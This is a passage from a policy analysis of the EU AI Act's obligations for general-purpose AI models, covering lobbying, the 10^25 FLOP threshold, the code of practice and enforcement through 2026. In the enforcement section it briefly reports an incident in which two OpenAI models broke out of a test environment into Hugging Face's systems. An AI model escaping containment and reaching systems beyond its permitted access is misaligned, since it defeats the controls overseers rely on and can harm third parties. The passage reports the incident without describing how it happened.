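Both companies had well-documented access to politicians. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department a little over two months after the company was founded. President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next.

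Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies "tipped the scales". Its best evidence for Germany is a set of lobbying papers in which Aleph Alpha asked legislators to regulate applications rather than models, as the German government later did. But the Commission's 2021 proposal had already taken this approach, so German officials did not need Aleph Alpha to suggest it. By signing the joint statement of 24 October, the company had also accepted documentation duties for every model and audits for closed ones. By November the German government was asking for weaker rules than these.

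There is less evidence for the suspicion that Mistral was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, and Green MEPs then asked the Commission to look into the matter. Corporate Europe Observatory cites reports that the American companies lobbied less towards the end of the negotiations, but it cites no document showing that they coordinated with Mistral.

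### The case against self-regulation

The non-paper angered Parliament. An unnamed official called it "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Brando Benifei had said on 15 November that leaving the rules to later implementing acts might end the deadlock but was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

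Smaller technology firms raised the most practical objection. European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which claims to represent 45,000 businesses, warned in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* that large developers would shift responsibility for compliance to the companies that used their models. A firm that builds a hiring tool can test it for discrimination, but it usually cannot retrain the underlying model or inspect its training data. The developer might disclose a known bias in a model card but would have no duty to fix it.

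Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, added that a security gap or bias in one model can spread to every application built on it. This is a good answer to the claim that the risks lie only in applications. The three governments had in effect accepted part of this argument, because they wanted developers to disclose what they knew about bias and security. Bareis went too far in claiming that there would be "no external check", since a public body could have checked the model cards, although it could not have punished anyone at first.

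Many researchers agreed that voluntary rules were inadequate. On 26 November AI4People's letter *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) accused the three governments of representing "non-European interests". It was addressed to Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz, Euronews (2023) reported. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that exempting foundation models went "completely against the European values of protecting the public". But hardly any of these critics still defended uniform duties. The DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted outside assessments for dominant models and as little regulation as possible for European start-ups. According to the Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*, another group of researchers and civil-society organisations backed the Spanish plan as a refinement of Parliament's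 position.

Both sides also made claims about cost. In DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), 33 industry associations supported the three governments and warned that a firm with 50 employees could pay more than €300,000 to bring one AI product to market. That figure came from a study for the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no obligations for foundation models, so it does not estimate the cost of Article 28b. If anything, it shows how much a small firm building on someone else's model might have to spend, which was the DIGITAL SME Alliance's concern.

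Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre that had scored providers in June, published its own rough estimate of compliance costs on 1 December. It proposed that all commercial providers publish a transparency report with 16 items, based mainly on Parliament's registration annex. The researchers judged that 13 items would add minimal cost, while listing the data sources, summarising the data, and describing risks and their mitigations would each add "some cost". They left out legal fees and could not estimate the cost of the stricter duties they proposed for high-impact models. The estimate is a good response to the claim that disclosure would ruin start-ups, but it does not address EleutherAI's complaint about quality management.

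### The December agreement

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November, one day after the non-paper. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and required every provider to document its models in model cards. Models with systemic risk, which the Commission initially wanted to identify by training compute, would face additional monitoring obligations. Codes of practice would explain how to comply, and the text did not mention sanctions. Fortune called this "weak sauce" compared with Parliament's demands, but the compromise became the basis for the talks after the three institutions met on 21 November.

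The Spanish presidency revised its compromise for a meeting of ambassadors on 1 December. France, Germany and Italy still did not support its approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. When the final trilogue began on 6 December, Eunews described foundation models as the hardest of three unresolved issues.

The negotiators nevertheless settled most of it overnight. By early 7 December, they had provisionally agreed that the Commission would keep a list of models with systemic risk and that providers of general-purpose AI would publish detailed summaries of their training content, IAPP reported. Disagreements over police use of AI kept the talks going until 8 December.

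Parliament secured binding duties for providers of general-purpose models, including a version of its copyright summary, and defeated the plan for self-regulation. In return it accepted lighter duties for most models and less public disclosure. The three governments got those lighter duties and an important role for codes of practice, but had to accept both legal obligations and the two-tier system they had opposed. The Council also dropped its plan to regulate general-purpose systems only where they might serve high-risk uses. Google failed to keep training compute out of the criteria.

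Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said it was "fine" after last-minute improvements. Corporate Europe Observatory noted in March 2024 that only GPT-4 was above the new compute threshold, so neither company had to meet the stricter obligations at that point.

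## The rules that replaced Article 28b, from the agreement to December 2026

The final AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Chapter V, which Prighter's *Chapter 5* reproduces, sets two levels of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 53 applies to all such models, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Systemic risk means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

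A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is close to Parliament's definition of a foundation model, but it no longer requires broad training data.

### The duties at each level

Article 53 requires every provider to write technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model, and to give that documentation to the authorities on request. The provider must also give downstream providers enough information to understand the model and meet their own obligations. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

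A provider is exempt from the two documentation duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the architecture and information on use. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Most open-source developers therefore ended up with lighter rules than they had proposed in 2023.

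At the upper level, Article 55 requires providers to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Bommasani and colleagues counted 25 requirements, most of them disclosures to authorities or downstream providers. For models below the upper level, they found only one that requires anything other than disclosure, and it concerns copyright. Providers of these models must describe their tests, but the Act does not set a minimum amount of testing.

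| Duty in Article 28b | Outcome | Position in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce foreseeable risks | Moved to upper level | Covers systemic risks only |
| Data governance | Narrowed | Providers document their data and bias checks |
| Safety, interpretability, corrigibility and similar goals | Mostly dropped | Testing and cybersecurity apply at the upper level |
| Save energy and measure its use | Narrowed | Providers document known or estimated energy use |
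| Documentation for downstream providers | Kept | Open-source models exempt below the upper level |
| Quality management system | Dropped | No direct equivalent |
| Public registration | Dropped | Providers notify the Commission of upper-level models |
| Keep documents for ten years | Narrowed | Applies to EU representatives of foreign providers |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Moved to AI systems | Article 50 |
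| Safeguards against illegal output | Dropped | Relevant only where the output is a systemic risk |
| Summary of copyrighted training data | Kept and widened | Covers all training content |

The loss of public registration matters most to outsiders. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, the training summary is the only thing providers must publish under the rules for general-purpose models. A researcher who wants to know how a company tested its model depends on what the company chooses to release.

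Incident reporting, which MEPs had cut from their own April 2023 draft, came back at the upper level. The duty to prevent illegal output also partly returned in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Since 2 December 2026, the regulation has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can breach the ban unintentionally if such output was reasonably foreseeable and the provider did not take adequate safety measures. This resembles Parliament's requirement for "adequate safeguards", but it covers only two kinds of content and applies to systems rather than models.

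### How a model reaches the upper level

A model belongs at the upper level if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training compute is "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, according to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

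Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets this condition, or once it knows that the model will. The provider can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the upper-level duties apply. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares this with the Digital Markets Act, under which a large platform can contest its designation as a "gatekeeper". The paper suggests that legislators let providers make this argument because so little was known about the risks specific to these models.

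The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII sets the criteria. SpringLex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the first three as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and training compute. The others include the model's inputs and outputs, its benchmark results, its autonomy and its number of users. A model that reaches 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

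The provider of a model above the threshold must therefore persuade the Commission that the model is harmless enough to avoid stricter treatment, while the Commission must justify imposing that treatment on a model below it.

The definitions are also somewhat circular, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* noted. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are defined by what the most advanced models can do. Most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4, such as disinformation and bias, had already appeared in smaller models. A provider could therefore argue that these are not systemic risks, however much harm they cause.

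### Where the number came from

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, but does not attribute any figure to a particular negotiator. It credits the Center for AI Governance with the idea of using compute to identify capable models. The highest figure had a public source in *Frontier AI Regulation*, where Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested it in July 2023 as an example of where regulators might draw a line. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number that October.

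The choice of threshold greatly affected how many models would be in the upper level. A model with one billion parameters crosses 10^21 operations after training on about 170 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which many small developers could manage. At 10^26, the upper level would probably have been empty in 2023. After the December agreement, the Commission explained that 10^25 would capture GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The negotiators seem to have chosen a number to fit the models they already wanted to regulate, rather than deriving it from a measured level of danger.

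### Three models under the old and new rules

For a typical language model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more. Three examples show the range:

- 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens give 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP.
- 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens give 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.
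- 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Article 28b would have given all three providers the same duties. Under the final Act, their duties depend first on whether each model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative test, which a model meets if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final versions.

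The smallest model would have met the draft test but fails the final one, so its provider probably has no duties under Chapter V. But the law firm Freshfields notes that the test can misclassify models in both directions. A smaller model may still be general-purpose if it performs a broad range of tasks well, and a larger one that only transcribes speech is not.

The 70-billion-parameter model falls under Article 53. If its provider releases it openly, only the copyright policy and the training summary are still required. The largest model falls under both articles, and its provider must notify the Commission even if anyone can download the model.

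The guidelines also spare most companies that adapt someone else's model from the obligations of a provider. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes a provider only if its changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that would be 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. Article 28b, by contrast, placed its generative AI duties directly on companies that specialised a foundation model.

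### Does compute identify the right models?

The main advantage of the threshold is that a developer can calculate in advance whether a model will cross it. The developer chooses the size of the model and the dataset before training starts, but may not discover what the model can do until months after release.

The cost of compute also keeps most small developers below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, would take almost 800 years to reach it at a sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A cluster of 5,000 would take about two months. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $14 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Volunteers could not afford that, but a start-up as well funded as Aleph Alpha could.

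Compute becomes a less reliable guide to capability as methods improve. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* predicted in 2023 that the threshold would "decay over time" as developers got more out of smaller models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later.

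Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Under the recital on compute, the operations used to generate this synthetic data count towards the threshold, but apparently those used to train the larger model do not. A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more compute on each answer. This compute is used after training, so it does not count towards the threshold.

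The EU threshold could also miss a specialised model that helps someone design a dangerous protein, because such a model may need far less compute than a chatbot. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a model for designing proteins, with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and used it to create a working fluorescent protein quite unlike any known in nature. That result is not evidence that ESM3 can design dangerous proteins. ESM3 did exceed the separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Biden had set in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

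Lowering the EU threshold would probably not bring ESM3 under Article 55. The model works with proteins rather than general text or images, so it is unlikely to count as general-purpose, and the Commission can designate only general-purpose models under Annex XIII. Article 28b would probably not have covered it either, because Parliament excluded models built for a limited set of applications. ESM3 is therefore a good argument for separate rules on biological models, but not for bringing back Article 28b.

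### The code of practice

Articles 53 and 55 leave much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code for the AI Office, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while its chapter on safety and security is only for those at the upper level. The first list of signatories had 26 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reported.

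Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still meet the underlying duties and show that it complies in some other way. Signatories do not get automatic legal protection. The recitals to the Digital Omnibus state that the code does not create a presumption of conformity. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU, and instead require it to publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

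The safety and security chapter restored some of what Article 28b had lost, but only for the most capable models. It generally expects providers to involve independent outside evaluators, which Parliament had listed as one suitable method. It also has a partial substitute for the quality management system. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of one of the code's commitments, explains that a provider must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and must give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. The study appeared in October 2026, more than a year after the code, and its stated purpose was to work out how to interpret the commitment.

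### Enforcement since August 2026

The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to correct or withdraw a model, and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, one and a half times the maximum in Parliament's text. The Commission can fine a provider solely for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

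Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had asked how developers protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release.

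It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Euractiv had found that many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none. The duty to publish these summaries, the only public disclosure duty that survived from Article 28b, had therefore worked badly during the year without enforcement.

The requests followed a serious incident in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's rapporteurs, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, although Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Incidents during testing also raise the question of whether the rules cover unreleased models. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that they may. A recital excludes a company's purely internal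 use of its own model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

The Commission has limited staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Digital Omnibus now requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but does not set a budget. Still, central enforcement looks like an improvement on Article 28b, which relied on national authorities. 高 reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national body would be the contact point for supervision.

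### Pressure to change the threshold

In August 2024, Bommasani and colleagues listed eight models above 10^25 FLOP, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. One was Mistral Large, so Mistral may have reached the upper level within months of calling the Act manageable. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported 12 models above the threshold, and a month later its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave more than 30. Both cite Epoch, which had already identified over 30 by June 2025, so the lower figure probably covers a narrower selection of models.

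*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, and that tens more models were about to cross it. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology develops, through a delegated act that Parliament or the Council can block within three months. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission's priorities included a review of the threshold but not work on the systemic-risk criteria. As of April, the Commission had not committed to a change, and in July the Digital Omnibus left the threshold at 10^25.

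The argument for a higher threshold is that the upper level was meant for the most advanced models, and a model just above 10^25 is no longer one of them. But such a model is no less dangerous than it was in 2023, and better methods may have made it more capable. Raising the threshold would keep the upper level small, but would also release providers from safety duties for models that legislators once considered risky enough to need them.
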